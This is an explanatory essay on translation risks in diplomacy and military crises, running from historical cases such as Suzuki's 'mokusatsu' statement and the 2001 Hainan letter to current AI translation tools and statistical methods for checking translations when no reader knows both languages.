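On 26 July 1945, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later, Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* it. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "kill". Its usual meanings include ignoring something and treating it with silent contempt, but some people have argued that he meant only that he was withholding comment.

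Japan's own news agency, Domei, used "ignore" in its English broadcast, and American newspapers reported that Japan had rejected the ultimatum. The first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. In 1950 Kazuo Kawai, who had edited an English-language newspaper in wartime Tokyo, published an article defending the milder meaning. Popular writers later claimed that one mistranslated word had caused the bombing.

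The rest of Suzuki's statement makes the milder meaning hard to accept. He called the declaration a rehash of earlier Allied demands, said it had no great value, and promised to fight on. Even with *mokusatsu* translated as "make no comment on", the statement would still have read as a refusal.

Historians have also questioned whether a different translation would have changed the American decision. General Thomas Handy signed the order to use the bomb on 25 July, the day before the Allies issued the declaration. American codebreakers were reading cables in which Japan's foreign minister refused unconditional surrender and hoped for Soviet mediation. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that American leaders needed a Japanese rejection to justify bombs they already intended to drop.

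Truman could still have cancelled the order, so a clear offer to negotiate might have mattered. But Suzuki's cabinet was too divided to make one, and "no comment" would have fallen far short of one.

According to a 1968 article in the US National Security Agency's internal journal, Suzuki shouldn't have used an ambiguous word for something so important, and whoever translated it should have pointed out the ambiguity. Both points hold whether or not the word affected the bombing. Suzuki also took none of the precautions described above. He was speaking at a press conference, Domei chose the English for him, and Japan sent no formal reply that the Americans could have examined line by line.

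### "Very sorry"

A difference between two versions can also help both governments. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission. China held the plane's 24 crew members and demanded an apology. Washington refused because it blamed the Chinese pilot for the collision.

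The crew went home after 11 days, once the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had given China's foreign minister a letter in English. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by Wang's family and the Chinese people, and "very sorry" that its plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, "very sorry" can be an admission of fault or only an expression of sympathy.

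Chinese tends to use separate words for regret and apology. *Yíhàn* expresses regret without accepting blame, while *dàoqiàn* is a formal apology. Chinese state media translated the letter with *shēnbiǎo qiànyì*, roughly "to express deep apology", which shares the character *qiàn* with *dàoqiàn*, the word China had demanded, but isn't quite the same. Beijing could tell its public that the Americans had apologised, while in Washington Secretary of State Colin Powell said there was nothing to apologise for.

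Neither government misunderstood the differing versions. Both had people who read English and Chinese, and their diplomats had argued over the English wording for days, so the differences were meant for the public at home. On one point, the Chinese version leaned towards admitting fault where the English "very sorry" left that open. The Chinese version helped to free 24 people, although this difference would count as an error by the standard used for hospital instructions or police questions.

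It's harder to tell how much the wording mattered compared with the two governments' interests. Washington wanted its crew back, and Beijing had reasons to avoid a long quarrel, including its bid for the 2008 Olympics and its plans to join the World Trade Organization. Beijing also kept the plane until July. If both governments had already decided to end the dispute, they might have found another phrase. But without one that each could defend at home, the crew could have stayed in China longer.

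A shared intermediary would have made this solution harder. If the two governments had adopted one official Chinese translation, someone would have had to choose between regret and apology, and one side would have had to object. An AI system that Washington and Beijing both used would also have had to use one or the other, and it would face a similar choice in translating the French text of Resolution 242.

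### What foreign ministries use now

France has the clearest public example of a foreign ministry using AI for translation. DiploIA has been available to about 13,000 diplomatic staff since May 2025, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*. It translates text and transcribes recordings in roughly 100 languages, but has no chatbot because staff hadn't asked for one. It can process an hour of recorded conversation in a couple of minutes.

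Virginie Rozière, the ministry's digital director, says that diplomats already have language skills and can now concentrate on proofreading and quality control. This fits a diplomat in Madrid who reads Spanish, but it is less convincing for 100 languages, since few embassies have someone who can proofread all the languages that might appear in their post. The ministry also plans to use feedback from diplomats to train the system in diplomatic language, which suggests that the system doesn't yet handle that language as well as the ministry would like.

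The ministry runs DiploIA in its own two data centres. Rozière says that by controlling its tools, the ministry also controls the risks of leaks, hallucinations and bias. This makes sense for leaks, because no text passes through an outside company. But a model that translates "grave concern" as "concern" will do so on any computer, so hosting it in Paris doesn't reduce bias. The ministry would have to test for that separately.

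US State Department staff can use an internal chatbot, StateChat, for translation and for drafting and summarising documents. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) lists broader uses of AI in diplomacy, including writing speeches, sorting consular emails and simulating negotiations. He urges the department to build a secure system for all its staff and to give every officer regular AI training. He expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term, not to replace them.

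South Korea is building its own diplomatic AI in a three-year project that began in 2025. The foreign ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026), describes pilot services that started early in 2026. The next phase adds reasoning models and groups of AI agents, extends the system to missions in Asia, and is meant to support strategic decisions. The announcement doesn't mention translation, but a ministry that uses a language model to analyse foreign documents may be translating them without calling it that.

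The German foreign office mainly uses AI to analyse large numbers of documents and support negotiations. In Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), Raphael Leuner, one of the office's data scientists, says it has chosen to rely mostly on open-source technology. He is concerned that many of the leading open models now come from China. A ministry that picked the best open model could end up using a Chinese one to read Chinese diplomatic notes. The translations might still be accurate, but the ministry would have a strong reason to test the model on those texts.

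In all these cases, AI helps one government's staff read or write. No two governments are publicly known to have agreed to pass their messages through a shared AI translator, as Nixon and Brezhnev did with a human interpreter they both relied on. International organisations have come closest, by trying AI interpretation at some multilingual meetings. Two governments might use a shared system in a secret channel, and armed forces have their own reasons to want one.

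Governments could still end up with a shared intermediary without deciding to, if their interpreters or officials rely on the same AI model. Suppose each side has a bilingual official who misses one critical error in ten. If they miss errors independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both ask the same AI model whether the translation is right, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share that gets past both could rise to nearly one in ten, leaving the second official of little use as a check.

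## AI translation in military and crisis communication

Armed forces translate large amounts of speech and text from people who don't know they are being monitored. Someone talking on a tapped phone never sees the translation and so can't correct it, whereas a government that gets a strange reply to a diplomatic note can ask whether the translation was right.

### What armed forces translate

The most detailed reporting on intercepts concerns Israel. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the Israeli military gathered phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance and used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate them. Analysts could then search the text for exchanges such as people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own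 targeting systems. By March 2024, the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The Israeli military says that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations. An analyst with hundreds of calls to get through may skip the extra step of listening to the original call. The military also says that its AI tools find targets faster without losing accuracy. The officer is anonymous, the investigation doesn't count the mistakes, and the systems date from 2024 or earlier.

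Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described an example from the same investigation in an interview with Democracy Now!. By Khlaaf's account, the system translated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result. Khlaaf didn't give the Arabic, but a common word for a payment, *dafʿa*, can also mean a batch, so a remark about money could easily be translated as one about a delivery. The account is second-hand, and the error may have been caught before it put anyone on a list.

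Captured phones and papers can contain more text than a unit's linguists could read in months. With machine translation, an analyst who doesn't know the language can sort through the text and send the interesting pages to a linguist. This use is sensible because a person reads the original before anyone acts on it. But the linguist never sees the pages the analyst rejects, so if a mistranslation makes an ammunition list look like a grocery list, probably nobody will find out.

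Armed forces also need to talk to allies and civilians. NATO introduced limited AI translation between English and French in September 2023, according to *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank that wants armies to hire more linguists instead. In Iraq, American troops used the Phraselator, a handheld device that matched a spoken English phrase to a fixed list and played a recorded translation, but couldn't translate the reply. People had translated every phrase in advance, so the device could play the wrong sentence but couldn't generate a new one.

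### Too few linguists

In 2016, fewer than 500 people in Britain's three armed services had professional proficiency in a foreign language, according to an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Under American guidelines, at least 80% of special operations forces should have some foreign-language ability, but in 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met that target. These shortages stem partly from British schools, where studying a language became optional for older pupils in 2004, and from planned cuts to the US military's language institute, according to the essay.

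Some of the shortage comes from poor management. An American Arabic linguist who served in Iraq recalled that half the team had trained in Korean and that the team did every job except their own. The special operations headquarters that choose which languages to prioritise couldn't explain their choices to government auditors.

Perhaps the best argument for AI translation in an army is that a single model covers dozens of languages, including ones nobody thought to prepare for. American reconnaissance planes carrying linguists flew over eastern Europe for months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The linguists could follow the Russian forces, but the Air Force had no Ukrainian linguists and didn't train any, a sergeant who managed its airborne language analysts told Air Force Times in a story also carried by Army Times (2022). Ukrainian is among the languages AI handles well.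 In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the best system's translations from English into Ukrainian scored higher than the professional ones. But that evaluation used written text, and linguists monitoring Ukrainian communications would need to translate speech into English.

The usual substitute for a military linguist is a local interpreter, who may have personal interests in the outcome. Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (2026) warns that a poorly vetted interpreter could use American intelligence reports to settle tribal, ethnic or business disputes. Interpreters' security status also limits what an intelligence officer can ask in front of them. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, local interpreters altered translations during the Vietnam War to avoid upsetting their American employers. An AI system lacks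 these personal motives, but its translations can still be biased.

### Little evidence from the field

Published accuracy figures for current AI translation in military use are very hard to find. The US government tested handheld speech translators for Iraqi Arabic and other languages in the late 2000s, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes machine translations from the Bosnian War as unreliable and sometimes "fatally flawed", but the technology in both cases is long out of date. *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps* (Simkins, 2025) describes soldiers trying translation tools during an exchange programme in Africa, which is closer to the conditions that matter. A trial like this can show whether soldiers like a device and whether it works in the heat, but it can measure faithfulness only if bilingual people check the translations.

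Battlefield speech is probably harder to translate than anything in the hospital or WHO tests. It comes over noisy radios, in dialect, from people who use slang and code words. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute cites research in which automatic recognition of Mandarin tones fell from about 95% for isolated tones to 80% in continuous speech. The essay doesn't date the figures, so they may describe older systems.

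The essay's simplest example is the English word "landing". Arabic uses *hubūṭ* for a plane and *inzāl* for a boat, so a system that translates "The landing begins at dawn" has to pick one. If it picks *hubūṭ* when the landing is by boat, the sentence would still look normal, and an Arabic-speaking ally might send troops to guard the airfield instead of the beach.

The essay also claims, less convincingly, that AI is useless for languages without military vocabulary, such as Uzbek. Uzbekistan's army must have words for its equipment, even if many come from Russian. And if a language has no word for something, a human linguist also has to describe it in other words.

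In a 2025 interview, the head of the language school in Israel's Intelligence Corps said the war in Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work, and that the military intended to recruit more linguists. This is the clearest verdict from a military, though the head of a language school has an obvious interest in giving it. It still carries weight because Israel's military has probably used AI translation in combat more heavily than any other military that journalists have been able to examine.

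### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false AI-written intelligence report circulated in the US military before anyone checked it. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

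An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, the chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence but removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look conventional.

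The military began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials didn't look more closely at the report until just before the operation, when they discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

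One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The first claim is factual and fits the rest of the story, but the second is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding. All four sources are anonymous, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) does not independently confirm CNN's account.

None of these accounts mentions translation. If the manifest or the intercepts were partly in Chinese, the chatbot would have had to interpret them to answer the question, but this is speculation, and shipping documents are often in English. The case shows only how unchecked AI text can lead a military to move its forces.

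It does help explain why a mistranslated intercept could be harder to catch. As far as anyone has reported, the officials who halted the boarding could examine the underlying intelligence themselves. If the false claim had come from a mistranslated phone call, then while planes were already in the air, they would have needed someone who understood the original language to check it.

An English retelling of the story also changed a small detail. CNN wrote that officials found the problem in a report an analyst had put together. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst found that AI had generated the report. The sentence reads well and uses nearly all the same words, but it credits the wrong person. Readers can compare the two articles in a minute because both are in English.

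In response, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), relies on press reports and doesn't independently confirm what happened. The senators want standards strict enough to keep AI-generated errors out of all intelligence that agencies circulate.

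CNN found that different parts of the US military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the output. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI models to all three million military and civilian personnel, many of whom will be able to translate with a chatbot long before they have a linguist to check the results.

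### An urgent warning, step by step

In an invented crisis, a warship is 15 nautical miles from Port Velin, the port in the first section's example, and heading towards it at 20 knots (nautical miles per hour). The naval command that guards the port sends a message to the ship's own command:

> Your ship is approaching Port Velin. If it comes within 12 miles, our forces may fire on it.

The ship will cross the 12-mile line in nine minutes. The table shows the message's path to the ship and back. Only one of the three translation steps would normally apply, and which one depends on who is responsible for translating.

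| Step | Where AI could enter | Who could catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| A duty officer writes the warning | A chatbot drafts or shortens it | The duty officer, by reading it |
| The sender's staff translate it | A translation model | A linguist on the sender's staff |
| Or a shared intermediary translates it on the way | A translation model that both navies use | Possibly nobody, unless the original arrives too |
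| Or the recipient's staff translate it, as on the Moscow–Washington hotline | A translation model | A linguist on the recipient's staff |
| A watch officer briefs the commander | A chatbot summarises the translation | The watch officer, by comparing the two |
| The commander gives orders to the ship | AI interpretation, if the fleet is multinational | The captain, by asking for a repeat |
| A reply goes back | The same systems in reverse | The sender, if the reply repeats the important details |

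Errors in the draft and the summary are the easiest to catch because one attentive person can read both versions and see, for example, that the summary has dropped the 12-mile limit. Catching the same mistake in a translation takes someone who knows both languages, and that person may be asleep or at another base.

Suppose the translation says "2 miles" instead of "12 miles". The captain now thinks the ship will reach the danger zone in 39 minutes instead of nine. The ship's command replies, "Understood. The ship will stay outside the limit," and this reply is translated perfectly. The sender takes it as a promise to turn back before 12 miles, then watches the ship cross that line. Although both sides have acted honestly on the words they received, the sender thinks the ship has broken its promise and may soon respond with an attack that the captain would consider unprovoked.

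Encryption wouldn't prevent this. It can keep outsiders from reading a message, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered it. But a translation system replaces the text with different words, so the signature can verify only the original, not whether the translation matches it.

Navies avoid part of the problem by agreeing on phrases in advance. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries including the United States and China adopted in 2014, contains short signals with fixed meanings. These work for common manoeuvres, much as the Phraselator worked for common questions, but they are little help when a commander has to explain why a ship is there or make a threat with several conditions.

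### How small error rates add up

A crisis rarely ends after one message. If each sentence has the same chance $p$ of containing a critical error, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in $n$ sentences is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a 40-sentence exchange with a 1% error rate, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. At 0.1%, it is about 4%.

| Chance of a critical error per sentence | At least one in 40 sentences | At least one in 400 sentences |
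|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 4% |

A system that translates 99.9% of sentences without a critical error would have about a one in three chance of making at least one such error during a long crisis with ten exchanges of about 40 sentences each. Nobody has published the true error rate for military messages, so these figures are only illustrative. The rate would depend on the language and on how many numbers, names and conditions the messages contain.

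If 1% of translated sentences contain an error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 40 sentences is 33%. But errors tend to cluster, because a system that mistranslates a term in one sentence will often mistranslate it in the next. In an extreme case, where errors always come in blocks of four sentences and the average rate is still 1%, the 40 sentences behave like ten blocks, and the chance of at least one error falls to about 10%. However, each failure then produces four wrong sentences that are consistent with one another, which makes them more convincing.

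A human check can help a lot. If a bilingual reviewer catches nine out of ten critical errors, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and the risk of a critical error in the 40-sentence exchange drops from 33% to 4%. This assumes the reviewer catches subtle errors as reliably as obvious ones and works as well at night as during the day.

Showing that a system is safe enough takes a lot of testing. To keep the risk of a critical error in 40 sentences below 1%, the system can make such an error in no more than about one sentence in 4,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, bilingual testers would have to read roughly 12,000 translated sentences without finding a single critical error. They would need to repeat the test for each language pair, and at least partly after each update. A large military could do this for the languages of its most dangerous rivals, but it would struggle to do it for all the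 others.

### Whether to rely on AI in a crisis

AI translation is fast, and speed can matter more than polish when a ship is nine minutes from crossing a line. If the only linguist needs ten minutes to reach a desk, even a perfect human translation arrives too late. An AI system takes seconds, works at any hour and can translate languages that no one on the base speaks. Even a system that makes a critical error in 1% of sentences has about a 98% chance of translating a two-sentence warning without one, which looks good compared with no translation at all.

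Faster translation can't do much about a delay, though, when the people who receive a warning don't know what to do with it. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet during operations against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. A voice on the radio said in plain English, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

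Time pressure also makes human review less reliable. SecurityBrief US reports that 79% of organisations in a survey on translation in defence work planned to keep a person involved in AI translation. Lilt, which sells translation services, ran the survey, and such plans are harder to keep in an emergency. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that machine translation can need up to three corrections per sentence, or as many as 120 in a 40-sentence exchange. Output from current systems would probably need far fewer, and a reviewer in a crisis could ignore clumsy style. But the reviewer still has to read everything in both languages, so the process can't be much faster than a person's reading speed.

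A hurried reviewer is most likely to miss believable errors, such as "2 miles". An officer who expects an attack is more likely to believe a translation that sounds hostile than one that sounds harmless. A system that softens threats would create the opposite danger, that officers underestimate a real threat.

A military can reduce some of these risks by using AI for the first reading while a linguist works from the original. The commander might start turning the ship after ten seconds, based on the AI translation, because a turn is easy to reverse, but wait for the linguist before opening fire. This only works if the original text arrives with the translation and the military still has linguists. It might not keep them, partly because AI is convenient.

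If two navies shared an AI translator, each would want to know who had trained it, who could change its instructions and whose computers it ran on. A linguist can't settle these questions about who controls the system. Even a military's own supplier may not share its aims. In their letter, the senators accuse the Pentagon of harassing an American AI company that was reluctant to let its products carry out attacks without human control. A foreign navy relying on such a company's model would have even less say than the Pentagon in how it worked.

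Distrust of AI translation can do damage even if nobody has tampered with the system. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warns in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that simple AI tools are weakening leaders' confidence in digital information. A government that regretted a threat could blame the translation, which might help both sides back down, as the two versions of "very sorry" did in 2001. But a commander who received a real warning could also dismiss it as a translation error and keep the ship on course.

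## Checking a translation when neither side reads both languages

A commander who receives a translated warning and can't read the original needs another way to check the translation. Several methods let people who read only one language do part of this checking. Some help the sender, who knows what the message should say, and others help the recipient, who has to act on it.

Careful reading is not enough to catch a bad translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were wrong, and chose the picture that matched each message. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages." Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind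 of error. Those with no Spanish didn't reliably notice any kind, even when the English was as clumsy as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." They often relied on a translation because they didn't know how to judge it, not because they thought it was right. Only 63 visitors spoke no Spanish, and nothing was at stake, but a recipient in a crisis who couldn't read the original would have much the same difficulty.

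Practice may not help much either. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people decide which sentences of machine-translated French speech needed a professional translator. People with fluent or intermediate French improved over 16 passages, but the 13 with only basic French didn't, and tended to ask for more professional translations than they needed. Seeing a transcript of the French helped people learn where the system failed. Highlighting likely errors made their decisions more accurate, but they came to depend on the highlights.

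### Back-translation

The sender can translate the message into the recipient's language, translate the result back, and compare it with the original. This takes seconds and needs no knowledge of the other language. It would have exposed the error at the Kansas traffic stop, where "search" became *buscar* and came back as "find".

Back-translation can raise a false alarm if the first translation was right and the return translation was wrong. It is more dangerous when the return translation hides a mistake by undoing it. Early research found that the idiom "tit for tat" could be translated badly and still come back perfectly. A word-for-word translation, for example, may mean nothing in the other language, but translating each word back would restore the idiom.

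Back-translation usually exposes random errors, since the return translation would have to make exactly the opposite mistake to hide them, but it can easily miss a system's consistent habits. If a Japanese official writes "Senkaku Islands", a system may use "Diaoyu" in Chinese, as NHK's subtitles did, and then turn "Diaoyu" back into "Senkaku". The official sees the right name and doesn't learn which one the Chinese reader saw. If the same system translates in both directions, someone who has tampered with it can also make the back-translation match the original.

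*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) suggests that back-translation leaves roughly one in ten ordinary mistakes hidden. In a test using Google Translate and English health information translated into five languages, about 87% of planted omissions and 90% of planted changes in meaning were still visible after back-translation.

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted 5,332 errors in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. A small language model's back-translations revealed 87% of the errors, not counting deleted conditions such as "after cleaning". After Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, that figure fell to 67%. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", it fell from 94% to 30%. The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals and wrote that instead of translating the altered text. About a fifth of its back-translations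 of unaltered text were word-for-word copies of the original English. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality still went up.

Training a translation system on diplomatic language could hide its errors when a translation is checked by translating it back into the original language. If a ministry's old protests nearly always say "grave concern", the system could restore the word "grave" even though the translation had lost it. This matters to foreign ministries because such training seems an obvious way to improve a system, and France's ministry plans to do something similar.

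Larger models may be less likely to hide errors when translating a text back. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that leading models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up when told to translate faithfully. This only partly answers Oksanen's result, because a model that preserves awkward phrasing might still hide a wrong obligation. Skorobogat and colleagues also ranked six models by how well text survived round-trip translation, and the ranking closely matched users' ratings (a correlation of 0.94). Back-translation is therefore a good way to choose a system, but even a good system can get an individual message wrong.

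The sender also has to notice the difference between the original and the back-translation. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 English speakers saw source texts beside versions that were either easy to read or more faithful. They rated the faithful versions of simple stories higher, but their ratings didn't reliably differ for complex literary and philosophical prose. They were rating overall quality rather than looking for errors, but a long diplomatic note is closer to the complex prose than to a simple story.

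### Physicians and Chinese discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on these methods. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They judged all the sentences first without help and then again with either a back-translation (35 physicians) or a quality estimate (30 physicians). Three physicians who knew both languages had already determined which translations were adequate and how much harm the others could do.

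Quality estimation scores a translation without a human translation for comparison. A neural network trained on people's ratings computes the score from the source and target texts. Mehandru and colleagues sorted these scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, into three labels. A score above 0.101 meant that the translation was consistent with the original, and a score below 0.072 meant that it had lost significant parts, so a difference of 0.03 could separate the best label from the worst.

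The quality labels improved the physicians' decisions overall, on a measure that also took their confidence into account. Back-translation didn't produce a significant overall improvement, but it was much better at exposing dangerous errors:

| Sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and drugs for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
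| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The system labeled two of the nine translations that could cause at least moderate harm as consistent with the original. Yet the physicians who used the labels reported more confidence in their tool (2.6 out of 5) than those who used back-translation (1.6). The back-translation group did worse on the adequate translations, probably because clumsy back-translations made good Chinese translations look bad.

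The study covered only 28 sentences, which Mehandru and colleagues had chosen partly because they were hard to translate, and the systems are now old. But the trade-off probably still exists. A method that makes people suspicious will catch more errors but also delay more good messages, and delay matters less for a hospital leaflet than for a warning to a ship.

### Automatic error detectors

A critical-error detector is a model that takes both the source text and its translation and classifies, with a yes or no instead of a score, whether the translation changes the meaning in an important way.

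*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested error detectors on three collections of English sentences with German translations. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the best detectors scored 0.98 on a collection made largely of artificial errors, 0.91 on a WMT collection from 2022, and only 0.65 on one from 2021 with subtler changes in meaning. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that a detector that finds artificial errors well may still miss subtler ones.

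Oksanen also tested a detector, using the same small model that had produced the back-translations. It found 22% of the planted errors before training and 90% after, again excluding deleted conditions. Training on a manufacturer's own manuals therefore made back-translation worse and direct checking much better, because the back-translator had learned to write the usual English, while the detector had learned to look for differences. The trained detector found 98% of removed negations and 96% of weakened obligations, but only 85% of changed numbers and 62% of changed units. Oksanen had deliberately trained it on different kinds of number and unit changes from those in the test.

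A simple program without any AI can fill that gap by comparing the numbers and units in the two texts. It would catch "12 miles" becoming "2 miles" every time, in any language whose numerals it can read. In Oksanen's test, such a program caught the number and unit changes but also flagged harmless differences, such as a unit written another way. Diplomats could prevent many of these false alarms by agreeing on one format for dates, times, distances and coordinates.

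### Why most alarms can be false

Oksanen checked some of the trained detector's alerts on real Finnish translations and found that most were false alarms. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because critical errors are rare.

Suppose that 2% of translated messages contain a critical error. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the good messages. Out of 10,000 messages, the result is:

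| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No critical error | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged messages are really wrong:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 14\%$$

Among the messages that pass, 40 of 8,860, or about 0.45%, are still wrong.

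The same detector would look far better in a laboratory test where half the messages contained an error, because 89% of its alarms would be correct. Half the translations in Chopra and colleagues' artificial collection were bad, but in their 2022 collection only 951 of 17,280 (5.5%) were.

The detector is still useful if people treat a flag as a reason to ask someone who reads both languages, not as proof that the message is wrong. A bilingual reader would then check 11% of the messages instead of all of them. If the reader corrected every error in that 11%, 40 errors would remain in the 10,000 messages instead of 200. In an exchange of 40 messages, the reader would have to check four or five, and the chance of at least one critical error would fall from 55% to about 15%, assuming errors are independent.

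Without a bilingual reader, a flag is much less useful, because the recipient can't tell the 14% of flags that mark real errors from the 86% that are false alarms. Officers who have seen six false alarms for every real error may start to ignore the flags.

### Questions answered from both texts

AskQE, the method from Ki, Duh and Carpuat's paper, compares the original with a back-translation fact by fact. A language model lists the facts in the original, and a second program discards any that don't follow from the text. The model then writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence, and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest an error in the translation.

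Suppose the warning about Port Velin comes back with "2 miles" instead of "12 miles" and "will fire" instead of "may fire". An invented set of questions might produce this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How close to the port can ships safely come? | 12 miles | 2 miles |
| When does the limit take effect? | After Friday | After Friday |
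| What could happen to ships that come closer? | Forces could fire on them | Forces could fire on them |

The question in the first row reveals the wrong distance. The question in the third row misses the change from "may" to "will" because it is about what could happen, not how certain it is. Ki and colleagues similarly found that AskQE had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". AskQE also misses errors that back-translation hides. If back-translation has already turned "Diaoyu" back into "Senkaku", a question about the islands' name will get the same answer twice.

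The AskQE paper tested the method on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. A program accepted or rejected each translation based on its AskQE score, and its decisions matched the professionals' judgement 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of the other automatic methods. This shows that the score carries useful information, but not that people can use it, because nobody had to read the questions in that test.

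The same researchers then tested the method on people in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). They asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on Covid-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them good and half bad enough to need a bilingual reviewer. They judged each translation first without help and then with one of four aids: highlighted errors, a short explanation written by a language model, a back-translation, or a table of questions and answers. About 18 people used each aid.

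| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% |
| Highlighted errors | 75% | 55% |
| Explanation by a language model | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Question table | 85% | 69% |

The question table did best on both kinds of translation, but its advantage over back-translation was small enough to be chance. Highlights hardly helped, because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. One participant pointed out that knowing a phrase is wrong isn't much use without knowing what it means.

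Explanations were nearly as good as the question table at exposing bad translations, but they also misled people more often. After reading one, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for back-translations and question tables. The explanations came from Llama 3, a 2024 model. A current model would probably write better ones, but they would also be more persuasive when wrong.

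Even with the question table, people accepted 31% of the bad translations, most of which contained a planted omission or change of meaning. The test may also have been easier than many real situations. Without any help, people accepted 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones, so they could already tell them apart to some extent. Spanish and English share many words, and someone who reads no Arabic would have fewer clues to the meaning of an Arabic text.

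The experiment covers only the sender's side. Recipients need other methods because, as Ki and colleagues note, back-translation would give people who read only the target language a text they can't read.

### Comparing independent systems

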